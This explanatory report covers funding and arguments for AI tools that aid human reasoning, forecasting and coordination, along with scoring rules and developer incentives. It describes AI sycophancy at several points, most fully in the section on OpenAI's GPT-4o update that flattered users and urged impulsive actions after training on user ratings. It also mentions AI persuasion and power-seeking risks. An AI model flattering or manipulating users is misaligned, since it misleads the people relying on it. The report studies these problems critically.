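# AI tools for human reasoning: why funders asked outside researchers to build them, and what came of it

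## What AI for human reasoning means, and who has paid for it

AI for human reasoning is work on AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true, foresee events and make decisions together. The Future of Life Foundation, one of the field's funders, uses the name for "AI tools for coordination and epistemics" in the announcement of its 2025 fellowship, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. "Epistemics" refers to how people form beliefs and how well those methods lead them to the truth. Coordination includes negotiating, settling disputes and keeping agreements. Since 2024, several foundations and research groups have urged outside researchers to build such tools and have paid some of them to do so. Outside researchers here are people who work on AI but not for a developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google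 DeepMind.

AI for epistemics is a narrower term for the part of this work that concerns belief. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an April 2026 article by the small research nonprofit Forethought, divides it into getting AI systems to give answers that lead people towards the truth and building tools that improve their users' thinking.

Work on truthful answers concerns the model itself. A researcher might ask a chatbot the same question in words a conservative would choose and in words a liberal would choose, and check whether the facts in the answer change. Or the researcher might measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving asked for both kinds of study in its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning. Work on tools leaves the model mostly unchanged and adds scaffolding, which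 is the prompts, search functions and other code that make it better at a particular task. The two kinds of work depend on each other, since a fact-checking program that runs on a sycophantic model will tend to confirm what its users already think.

Earlier, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden drew a different distinction, between how good AI systems are at finding things out and whether people trust the results appropriately. People can trust AI too little or too much, and a better model does not by itself fix either problem. Setting up an independent body to report on how truthful popular chatbots are would be work on trust. Finnveden thought such work was no less important than the technical work, though he wrote far more about the latter.

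Philosophers study a related subject. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI output at all, when so much of how the systems work is opaque. The funders start from the assumption that people in law, politics and research already rely on these systems and will do so more, and they want that reliance to turn out well.

### What the tools do

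A forecasting aid takes a question about the future and returns a probability. For example, someone at a relief agency might ask how likely a border is to close before September. The program searches the news, checks how often similar borders have closed, and returns 35% with an explanation.

Fact-checking tools look up a claim's source, then that source's source, and so on. Coefficient Giving calls a tool a "fact-checker" if it judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and a "fact-tracer" if it reports the claim's history, such as who first printed a quotation that people now attribute to Churchill.

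A deliberation tool helps a group exchange views, find agreement or reach a decision. Coefficient Giving suggested one that would read an argument between two people and propose a bet to settle part of it. If they disagree about whether a rent cap will stop new building, the tool might suggest a bet on the number of building permits in the city next year. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes more ambitious negotiation software. It would take in each side's private information, keep it confidential, and search many possible agreements for ones that everybody would accept.

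Decision aids are the tools used closest to the moment of choice. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe software that adds each new piece of information to a record of everything an organisation believes, and flags where a plan may need rethinking. For example, if a health ministry had planned its vaccine orders around one supplier, the software would warn it when bad news came in about that supplier's factory.

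These types overlap. For example, a forecast of what emissions will be if a carbon tax passes is partly a decision aid.

### How to score a forecast, and why a group decision has no such score

Judging a tool requires ground truth, an independent check of whether its answers are right. Forecasting has it because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Forecasting also requires people to state their predictions as numbers. In explaining why it funded this work, Coefficient Giving points out that "probably" could mean 60% to one speaker and 90% to another, and nobody can check a forecast that vague.

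Numerical forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance took place. The idea also applies to a chatbot that states its confidence in its factual answers.

Calibration alone is a weak test, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and tells nobody anything. So forecasters generally use a score that also rewards informativeness, and the commonest is the Brier score. Take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the questions:

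Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning averages 0.21 over the long run. If a rival says 90% on a quarter of the same days and 10% on the rest, and it rains as often as she predicts in both groups, she averages 0.09, even though she is no better calibrated.

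Squaring the error means that a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and if she hedges and reports 50%, it is 0.25. In general, when the true chance is q and she reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Coefficient Giving defined accuracy by such rules in its call.

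The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster, so everyone will score worse on coin-flip questions than on near-certainties, and comparing two tools means little unless both answered the same questions. A forecast can also be accurate but useless. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%. The election matters a great deal, but most people would do nothing differently on hearing the new number.

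Suppose a city council uses a deliberation tool and then votes to build a tram line. It is hard to tell whether the tool helped the council decide well, because nobody can see how it would have voted otherwise. If the tram loses money, the choice may still have been sensible and the result bad luck. Luck also has little chance to average out, because a council makes only a few large decisions a year, whereas a forecasting tool can answer hundreds of questions in a month.

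An experimenter could fix some of this by randomly choosing which groups get the tool. But someone would still have to judge which groups had decided well, and the members of a divided council may disagree about that because they want different things. Grades from a panel of experts would measure how closely the decisions matched the panel's own views.

It is easy to measure whether people agreed at the end, changed their minds or liked the tool, but none of these shows whether they reasoned better. Finnveden observed that persuading somebody is easier to measure than persuading them of something true. Forethought sees the same problem in software meant to clarify concepts. People are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an explanation has cleared something up or merely feels satisfying, so a developer who trains a system on what users find helpful could end up training it to persuade.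 Even forecasting has a similar problem when the event is decades away, because the outcome will come too late to help anyone improve the tool.

As a partial substitute, Finnveden and Coefficient Giving both proposed testing whether people are better or worse informed after talking with an AI system. This works when the tester already knows the answers, so it suits fact-checking tools fairly well and deliberation tools much less. For this reason alone, the evidence on different kinds of tool is likely to be uneven, whatever their merits.

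### Who pays, who recommends, and how they are connected

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) is an incubator affiliated with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an older nonprofit that has the same mission and does research, advocacy and grant-making. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe FLF's role as "incubating new organizations and major projects". FLF also funds work directly. It paid the fellows in its 2025 programme, counted itself among the potential funders of what they made, and has since supported several of their projects, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter.

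Forethought studies how the world might get through a transition to AI systems much more capable than people. One of its ongoing questions is which beneficial uses of AI to speed up. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it. Its role in AI for human reasoning has been to publish articles recommending what others should build and fund. Donations fund its own work. Its *2025 Fundraiser* gives a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026, and its later appeal, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, reports $5.2 million raised in twelve months.

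Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. It works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that sum for global health alone. Only a very small part of Coefficient Giving's funding has gone to reasoning tools, mostly through a Forecasting Fund that it closed in spring 2026.

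The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit launched in 2024, makes grants to what it calls "philosopher-builders", technologists who start from a view of what their product is for. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has funded more than 150 projects on human autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralisation. Its money comes mainly from individuals and foundations committed to "the principles of a free society".

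FLF, Forethought and Coefficient Giving have close ties. FLF, which pays for tools of this kind, also supported Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on *AI Tools for Existential Security*, according to the paper's acknowledgements. In that paper, which Forethought published in 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt urged people to speed up the development of such tools. Some of FLF's money probably comes from a single gift, a large donation in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That donation funded FLI's endowment, and Impala's database entry on the *Future of Life Institute* lists $25 million going from FLI to FLF, though a third-party database is weak authority for the exact figure.

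Several people also have ties to more than one of these organizations. Oly Sourbut, whom the Future of Life Institute Podcast introduced as a researcher at FLF, co-wrote six of the articles on Forethought's page for Owen Cotton-Barratt, all from December 2025 to April 2026. Finnveden once wrote for Open Philanthropy's research team and has since written with Cotton-Barratt for Forethought. He also gave "substantial input" to Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, which also thanks Cotton-Barratt. Coefficient Giving has evaluated Forethought and recommends it to other donors.

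None of this is hidden, and the few people interested in such a young field are likely to know each other. But it means that when Forethought and Coefficient Giving agree on what the world needs, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two. Cosmos comes from a different circle. Its founding essay set it apart both from people who mainly want to save humanity from extinction and from those who want to "build god", and it came to truth-seeking tools through a concern for individual autonomy. Its support for similar projects is therefore somewhat better evidence of independent agreement, at least about the aim.

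They also agree that the market will leave something undone. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* gives as one reason for its grants that such projects "may not match the commercial priorities of a for-profit lab". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are more guarded. They expect companies to build most of the valuable applications not long after the technology allows, and think outside effort might bring some forward by only a few weeks or months and others by many months or even years. A grant's value depends heavily on how much time it saved. Its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is close to zero if a developer was about to release the same tool to hundreds of millions of users. Judging the grants therefore requires knowing whether developers would have done this work anyway and what the money yielded.

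## 2024 to March 2025: the first project lists and the proposal to speed up chosen tools

*Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024) came out in January 2024, a year and a half before the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship started. It listed work that people could begin if they expected AI to transform society within about ten years. Finnveden credited many of the ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. Before listing the projects, he discussed how AI might affect people's ability to learn and agree on what is true, and he thought it could either strengthen or weaken that ability.

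On the hopeful side, people might eventually have better reason to trust an AI system's honesty than they usually have to trust a human expert's. That would take progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. AI would also make investigation much easier. Society can sometimes converge on an answer today when the evidence is overwhelming, and AI systems could gather that much evidence for much harder questions. Researchers can also control what an AI system has seen, which is much harder with a person. They could train one only on material written by the end of 2020, ask it about events in 2030, and see which ways of reasoning led to the right answers.

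Finnveden also expected AI to become much better than people at persuasion, partly because a single system could practise in more conversations than any human ever has. People's beliefs might then depend on what the system's controllers wanted them to believe. He also worried about personal assistants that filter the news. Such an assistant can protect its user from manipulation, but she could also ask it to screen out every argument for a view she finds repugnant, and she would then never find out if that view was correct. A slower harm might come from handing decisions over to AI. Until now, people and groups have needed somewhat accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but once AI makes their decisions, they can believe almost anything without losing influence. Finnveden didn't know how much this need for accuracy had shaped people's beliefs in the past, but he couldn't rule out that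 it had mattered a lot.

### Why not wait for better AI?

Later AI systems will presumably be better at solving these problems, and Finnveden counted this among the best arguments against working on many questions about AI early. He replied that nobody knows whether good AI advice will arrive before or after the AI capabilities that people need advice about. In a footnote, he added that it might arrive after, because current methods of training AI work best where feedback is plentiful. Developing dangerous technology probably offers more feedback than policy analysis, where it can take years to learn whether a treaty was a good idea.

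Finnveden was thinking mainly about how to handle the risk that AI systems with goals of their own seize power. Hardly anyone wants that to happen, so he thought most of the danger came from people underestimating the risk. In his August 2024 article for Forethought, he wrote that his own estimate of its probability would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. He offered no calculation for this, but it explains why someone worried about AI takeover would want to fund forecasting software. One objection is that the advice would come from the same kind of system that people have reason to distrust. Finnveden replied that people might safely consult weaker systems about stronger ones, or rely on AI for answers they can spot-check.

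His other reason for urgency was path dependence, where early events may determine later ones in a way that is hard to undo. People whose judgement has become bad enough may no longer recognise a better method. Trust takes years to earn, so an institution that people will need to trust in ten years should perhaps start building its record now. Finnveden also saw an opportunity to seek agreement on using AI before anyone knows what it will conclude. For example, both sides of the minimum wage debate might agree today to give some weight to an AI system's analysis of the policy's effects, but once the results are known, the side that lost will have a motive to call the system unreliable.

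Finnveden thought the case for path dependence was weaker than the case that AI will greatly affect what people believe. His point about reputation can also be a reason not to release tools early. A fact-checker released while its underlying models are weak will build up a record of errors, which people may remember after the models improve.

### What to build, and what to leave to others

Several of the organisations proposed in the January list were based on existing ones. One would use AI to do for many subjects what GiveWell does for charities, reviewing the evidence thoroughly and publishing its reasoning so that others can check it. Another would resemble the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress estimates that don't come from the president's staff. Finnveden also suggested laws against manipulation, which might require a political campaign's chatbot to cite a source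 for every claim or take the same position with every voter. He said he wasn't sure what such laws should look like, and in August he warned that a ban on blatant falsehoods could be used to push political agendas.

One of the tools for individuals would search everything a person had told it about her views and point out contradictions. Finnveden credited Fin Moorhouse, later the host of Forethought's podcast, with noticing a danger in this. A person who firmly believes one conspiracy theory may need to adopt several more to make her beliefs consistent, so pointing out contradictions could lead her further from the truth.

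By August, Finnveden had become more selective. In the Forethought article, he wanted AI's epistemic abilities to grow faster than its other abilities, and he proposed three comparisons that would show whether this was happening. The first was between how good a system is at persuading people of true things and how good it is at persuading them of anything at all. The second was between how useful it is for understanding the world and how useful it is for building new technology. The third was between how much it knows and how much of that knowledge people can get out of it. For example, an AI system trained to predict share prices might develop a rich theory of the economy while its owners saw only its predictions.

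Finnveden then asked which projects would still matter after a few years. AI researchers use the phrase "the bitter lesson" to describe how general methods that use more computing power have tended to overtake systems that rely on human expertise. A forecasting program with hand-written steps (look up how often similar events happen, list the special circumstances, adjust) could be overtaken in the same way when the next model comes out. He also advised against building things that industry already had huge incentives to build, such as better general-purpose agents.

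Finnveden preferred projects that turn computing power into training data. In the Forethought article he imagined one AI system writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another answering them with probabilities, and another reading the paper the next day and marking the answers. For forecasts of one to twelve months, he expected too few results to train a system this way, so researchers would compare styles of reasoning and teach the ones that did best. For forecasts beyond a year, the outcomes would come too late to train on at all, so he would use whatever had worked for the one-to-twelve-month forecasts, provided that people could understand it. A finding such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" might still hold for a forecast about 2040, while an incomprehensible 100,000-word prompt that happened to score well might not.

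Old events could supply more data if researchers could train a capable model without letting it see what happened next. Finnveden called this past-casting and thought it harder than it sounds. Websites revise old articles, and the revisions can reveal the outcome. Halawi and colleagues, who built a forecasting system in 2024, avoided the problem by limiting it to a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. A more ambitious method is to train a model on all its data in chronological order. A developer would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, so someone would first have to show on small models that it doesn't make the model worse. Experiments on how people reason with AI help are difficult to run on past events, because the participants already know what happened.

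Much of this advice favoured work close to the developers. Forethought published it two years before many of the grants to outsiders had produced anything, and Finnveden already thought outside projects might become uncompetitive once developers kept their best systems in-house. He wanted people inside those companies to start work on forecasting and similar help, or at least wanted outsiders to consult and impress them. An outside tool could then be worth building as a demonstration, even if nobody used it for long. He was only "somewhat" keen on this route because he didn't know whether good forecasting would sway people who had already formed an impression of how clever the models were.

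### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from knowledge to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. They sorted the most useful AI applications into three clusters. The epistemic cluster contains forecasting, fact-checking and AI for philosophy, which they included because they feared that humanity could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing. The coordination cluster covers negotiation software and tools for checking that parties keep agreements. Talking to Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob called the last one the "cop-out" cluster. It addresses particular dangers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA that could produce a pandemic virus, or by automating research on AI safety.

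She also explained how an AI inspector might work. Suppose two states promise not to use their AI chips for a certain purpose, but neither wants the other to know where its data centres are or what they do. One state could show everything to an AI system that the other trusts. The system would report only whether the first state was keeping its promise, and its operators would then reset it to erase what it had seen. Vaintrob acknowledged that this needs more thought, and both sides would have to be able to verify the erasure.

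The general strategy, called differential AI development, is to speed up protective uses of AI relative to dangerous ones. It can involve slowing things down as well as speeding them up, and it can concern either the basic design of AI systems or what people use them for. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) explained why they concentrated on speeding up uses. Anyone can build a useful tool without first getting worldwide agreement, whereas attempts to delay a technology antagonize its developers, and if one investor withdraws, another may step in.

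They identified four inputs that people could supply:

- **Data and evaluation.** A team that wants AI to help people avoid bad decisions could collect examples of known mistakes. It could also write a benchmark, a standard test that developers can train against and compete on. For forecasting, Vaintrob suggested dated records of events in some tiny city, since a model is less likely to have picked up the outcomes from everything else it has read.
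- **Scaffolding and other improvements to a finished model.** These can be cheap, and they often apply to one task in particular.
- **Computing power.** As AI takes over more research, the progress of each field will depend increasingly on how much computing power somebody assigns to it. Few outsiders own much, so their part is mostly to persuade developers and governments.
- **Removing barriers to use.** A ministry may need better privacy protection or a simpler interface before it can adopt a tool that already works.

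Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt left out new learning algorithms because improving them usually helps every application at once. They also noted that an indirect way of supplying an input is sometimes better. For example, if a field lacks good data, a prize for better benchmarks might do more than collecting the data oneself.

They then recommended that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk make this their focus immediately, and said that more than half might do so once the applications had become important. They argued that the area was under-explored, that it let a few people direct a great deal of AI labour, and that many could work on it in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for a small number of positions of influence. These arguments don't explain why the share should be 30% rather than 10% or 50%. One reader who commented online agreed that the area was neglected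 but put the share closer to 5%. The 30% figure covers all three clusters, including automated safety research, so only some of those people would build fact-checkers and forecasting tools.

### How a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also argued that small differences in timing can have large effects, which matters because outside effort might bring some tools forward by only weeks or months. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and the safeguard against it in 27, leaving the world exposed for three months. Bringing the safeguard forward by two months would cut the exposure to one month, and bringing it forward by four would prevent the exposure entirely, because the safeguard would arrive first.

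| Case | Danger arrives | Safeguard arrives | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| Safeguard two months sooner | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Safeguard four months sooner | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Safeguard four months sooner, danger two months sooner | 22 | 23 | 1 |

If a project brings the safeguard forward by s months and the danger forward by d months, the world is exposed for 3 − s + d months, or not at all if that number is negative. The last row of the table shows why d matters. The worry about speeding up AI in general is that d could be large.

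Nobody knows the real dates, so a speed-up is less likely to reverse the order than the example suggests. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to be early, one month late, three months late or a year late. A two-month speed-up removes no exposure in the first case, one month in the second and two months in each of the others, an average of one and a quarter months. It closes the gap completely only in the second case. A funder who accepts the argument should therefore expect mostly to shorten dangerous periods and only occasionally to prevent one.

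Vaintrob also thought that short leads would become more valuable as AI progress sped up. If progress doubles in speed, a tool built on models one month newer gains as much ability as it would once have gained from models two months newer. She gave the example of treaty software that would ordinarily get its next big improvement in a month, when governments could really use it now.

The argument fits some tools better than others. DNA screening clearly corresponds to a specific danger, AI that can design viruses, as does software that flags manipulative arguments, since AI can produce them. A general forecasting tool has no single corresponding danger. It has to be ready before particular decisions, whose dates are even harder to guess. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt partly allowed for this in a footnote, noting that the order in which technologies arrive isn't all that matters, because other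 systems may need to build on a tool, which also takes time.

### Can outsiders gain those months?

Moorhouse raised an economist's objection with Vaintrob, that an investor who cares about the public good may simply displace one who doesn't and who then invests in something else, so the tool arrives no sooner. She agreed that this happens but thought AI applications had far more openings than people to fill them. She said models often have an ability for months before anybody turns it into a usable product. She recalled that the research group Epoch AI had found that better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding could fairly easily improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more computing power. That finding supports the view that products lag behind what models can do, but not that outsiders will close the gap sooner than companies would.

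The reader who preferred 5% doubted this for epistemic and coordination tools in particular. He argued that somebody will build them because politicians want to know which policies will be popular, and companies would pay for help in negotiating a merger. He would have put most of the effort into automated safety research, which he thought companies had less reason to fund. One author replied that speeding up a tool can be worthwhile even if a market for it will eventually appear, and that the same reasoning would count against safety research, since whoever is winning the race to build powerful AI has an obvious interest in making it safe. The reply is fair, but the whole calculation depends on the size of the speed-up, which remains unknown.

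It may also be impossible to develop some safeguards much sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's article was building AI agents for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software does what its designers specified. He largely agreed with the article, but said that using such proofs to secure the systems that contain an AI would be too expensive until AI had advanced further. If a safeguard depends on the same advances that create the danger, spending more money on it now will not make it available much sooner.

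A finished tool helps only if people use it. A safeguard ready in month 23 prevents nothing if no ministry adopts it until month 28. Vaintrob raised this worry several times. She suggested either improving the platforms people already use, perhaps with a published test of how much better informed their users become, or building for a known group, such as researchers trying to keep up with a fast-moving field.

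### Does the lead last?

A new general model can suddenly make a specialised tool obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave the example of older translation software, which deep learning replaced. They also expected automation to make much of today's work very easy to repeat later.

Their main reply was that a lead need not last if it comes at the right time. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a general model due in month 25 will do the safeguard's job with no special effort. Without a special tool, the world would then be exposed for one month instead of three. A special tool ready in month 23 still prevents that month of exposure, even though everyone abandons it in month 25. But the benefit is two months shorter than a funder expecting three months of safety had planned on.

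Some leads may also grow over time, because better forecasting software this year might produce training data for next year's or help automate the research behind it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested favouring good datasets over scaffolding written for one model, and choosing work that is hard to automate, such as anything that needs human participants or slow biological experiments. Finnveden had put more weight on durability from the start, though he too acknowledged that a short-lived project could teach its builders skills they could reuse.

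Their critic thought data would be easy to compile when needed, since most organisations never delete their documents. The reply was that he was thinking only of the AI safety field's own notes. International negotiators' working papers would also be valuable, and nobody in AI safety has them.

### Could it bring the danger forward as well?

For many people who worry about AI, the most serious objection is that work on good applications will also speed up AI in general and leave less time to prepare. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answered it differently for different tools. Negotiation software is far from the core of AI research. It might add to the excitement that attracts investors, but it might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. These opposing effects are probably both small. A system that can do safety research, however, may also help to automate other research.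 For such systems, they said, one has to weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if it went without the tool and AI arrived later. They gave no general answer, and people who disagree about the value of a month's delay will disagree about which tools are worth speeding up.

Finnveden had faced the same objection in January 2024. He preferred drawing out abilities a model already has over giving it new ones, and he accepted that this too could speed up AI research. But he thought developers could probably reach dangerous models by fairly straightforward scaling and tinkering, so better reasoning tools would make little difference to when that happened but might do a lot to prevent mistakes. He advised working on forecasting rather than coding ability, which is commercially attractive and feeds directly into AI research. For similar reasons,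 he declined in August to recommend work on training models with synthetic data, even though past-casting over a century or more would need it.

When Coefficient Giving asked for proposals on forecasting and sound reasoning, it acknowledged that its grants might do harm by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks. It judged the net effect more likely to be good, because the sums were modest, the projects focused on particular tasks rather than the underlying models, and the tools should make AI more transparent and better calibrated. It also wrote the call to avoid rewarding work on AI's ability to deceive or to act independently.

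This is a reasonable answer for a fact-checker, but it relies on the grant being small, and a grant too small to speed up AI in general may also be too small to speed up the tool by much. It can speed up the tool alone only if the work is narrow enough to advance one application and little else, and narrow work is less likely to last. A good dataset outlives many models partly because any developer can train on it, so it may also speed up AI in general. Benchmarks have the same problem, and another online commenter wondered whether some well-known ones had done more to intensify the race between developers than to help anyone understand AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended tests on which progress carries over as little as possible to other tasks, though they accepted that some of it will.

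### Who gets the tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned that better coordination tools could help a small clique take power and keep it, since conspirators also have to negotiate and trust one another. They also warned that software that makes promises binding could make threats binding too, setting off a race to extort others. Such software could also commit humanity to choices it isn't yet wise enough to make. They offered little in reply to these dangers beyond pointing to further discussion elsewhere.

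Their case for speeding up chosen tools makes the problem harder. They saw it as an advantage that people can build beneficial applications without anyone's permission, and they expected nearly everyone to welcome the results. That expectation is plausible for pandemic monitoring. But if a tool helps some groups act together against others, the builder's own opinion that it is beneficial may be the only check on it.

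Finnveden's August article for Forethought came closer to an answer, at least for tools that improve judgement. He wrote that if such tools became powerful enough, it could be essential for developers, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each could check the others. He also wanted institutions with different political loyalties to test AI systems or train their own, and see whether the systems reached the same conclusions. A small outside team can help by publishing its software, but it can't give an opposition party the computing power to run it on a government's scale.

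## Why AI developers were expected to leave this work undone, and what they built

AI developers have far more money and computing power than any fellowship, and most outside tools run on their models. So the people who wanted outside projects had to explain why these companies would neglect useful reasoning tools. They pointed to commercial incentives in three texts from 2025 and 2026, which stress different parts of the explanation.

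### The argument from incentives

Coefficient Giving gave the fullest version of this argument in its call for proposals. It expected developers to concentrate on agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and to improve them largely by working on "easy-to-measure tasks of clear economic importance". Programming fits that description well because tests can check code and companies pay for code that works. A tool that helps a minister notice that her argument is circular is harder to evaluate and sell.

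Developers lose customers over some errors. If an AI legal assistant invents a court case, the lawyer who cites it gets into trouble and the firm cancels its subscription. Coefficient Giving therefore expected developers to reduce fabricated facts anyway, and thought mature AI research assistants would generally stop making up academic papers. It worried about subtler errors and biases that do no commercial harm. For example, an assistant might summarise the evidence a little more favourably when the wording of a question reveals what the user hopes to hear. The user never sees the answer a different wording would have produced, so she doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

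Flattery is a harder case because the developer may gain from it. Mild sycophancy often leaves users more satisfied, so Coefficient Giving expected market forces to consistently push developers toward it.

None of this explains why a start-up wouldn't sell a better fact-checker. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's more general answer was that markets need time when a field has more opportunities than people to pursue them. They expected the longest waits for tools that earn little, are hard to imagine in advance, or depend on something other than AI. A year later, Forethought added that weak models were no longer the main obstacle. It was fairly confident that people could already build several very useful applications on existing models but hadn't done so. It didn't name the applications there, so the claim is hard to check.

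Forethought's 2026 article also raised a worry about the builder's motives. Building a fact-checking tool involves thousands of small design decisions, such as how prominently to display doubts, and the tool's owner also decides who gets access and at what price. A company that needs revenue may make these choices differently from one that only wants its users to be right. Its tool might also recommend itself over better rivals, which is one possible cause of what Forethought calls trust lock-in, lasting reliance on a tool that does not deserve it.

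Like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Forethought wanted people to persuade the leading AI companies to put computing power into reasoning tools, but it doubted that these companies have the right incentives. It admitted that organisations with both ample resources and good incentives may be hard to find. As a compromise, it suggested that poorer organisations with better incentives could test the tools and publish the results.

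### Will not, not yet, or not to be trusted

These premises support at least three conclusions, though people often treat them as support for only one. The three are that developers will not build reasoning tools, that they will build them later than the world needs them, and that people shouldn't rely on the versions developers build.

A single serious product from an AI developer that anyone can use refutes the claim that developers will not build that kind of tool. A research prototype is weaker evidence against it, because the company may never release the prototype.

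The claim that developers will be late can be tested by comparing when a developer releases a tool with when models became good enough to run it. If the dates are close, there is no gap for a grant to fill. The claim is much stronger if a good prototype sits in a laboratory for years while public bodies could be using it. Even if developers are late, a start-up may fill the gap for profit, and a grant to someone else would then achieve little.

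A developer can launch many products and still be distrusted. To earn trust, it would need to do well on independent tests in situations where accuracy is against its interests. The testers could ask its model about the company's own lawsuits, or check whether the model disagrees with a user who plainly wants agreement. They would have to run the same tests on outside tools, since nonprofits have donors and strong opinions that could bias them too.

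The right kind of grant depends on which claim is true. If developers will never build a tool, someone else has to pay to build a whole product and keep it running. If they will build it late, a quick, temporary version may be enough. If the problem is trust, money might do more good spent on testing than on building.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took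 about a day.

The cause lay partly in how OpenAI trains its models. In the later stages, a model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Which replies score highest depends on how much weight each signal gets. For example, suppose a user announces that she is quitting her job to sell candles. In this example, with invented numbers, a signal for helpfulness and accuracy gives a frank reply 0.8 and a gushing one 0.3, while a signal for popularity gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the first signal gets four-fifths of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.42. If it gets only two-fifths, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.56.

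For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not work out how much each change had contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release failed in a way that closely fits Coefficient Giving's argument. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

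By OpenAI's own account, which it had little reason to make up, it trained a model partly on what users liked, released it because trial users liked it, and found that it flattered people. But Coefficient Giving worried mainly about mild sycophancy, and this was flagrant enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Flattery that people can recognise evidently does hurt companies. A milder version might have pleased the trial users just as much and stayed in place.

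OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems such as hallucination (made-up facts) block a launch even when user ratings were good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop releases. If OpenAI has kept these promises, the scandal led it to close part of the gap that outside researchers hoped to fill.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

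Models also differ in whether they decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them with factual questions on many subjects and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining to answer. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

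| Model | Developer | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

These differences are large in practice. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Of the 42 in every 100 that it missed, it gave a wrong answer to about 5 (11%) and declined the rest. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have given about 25 wrong answers.

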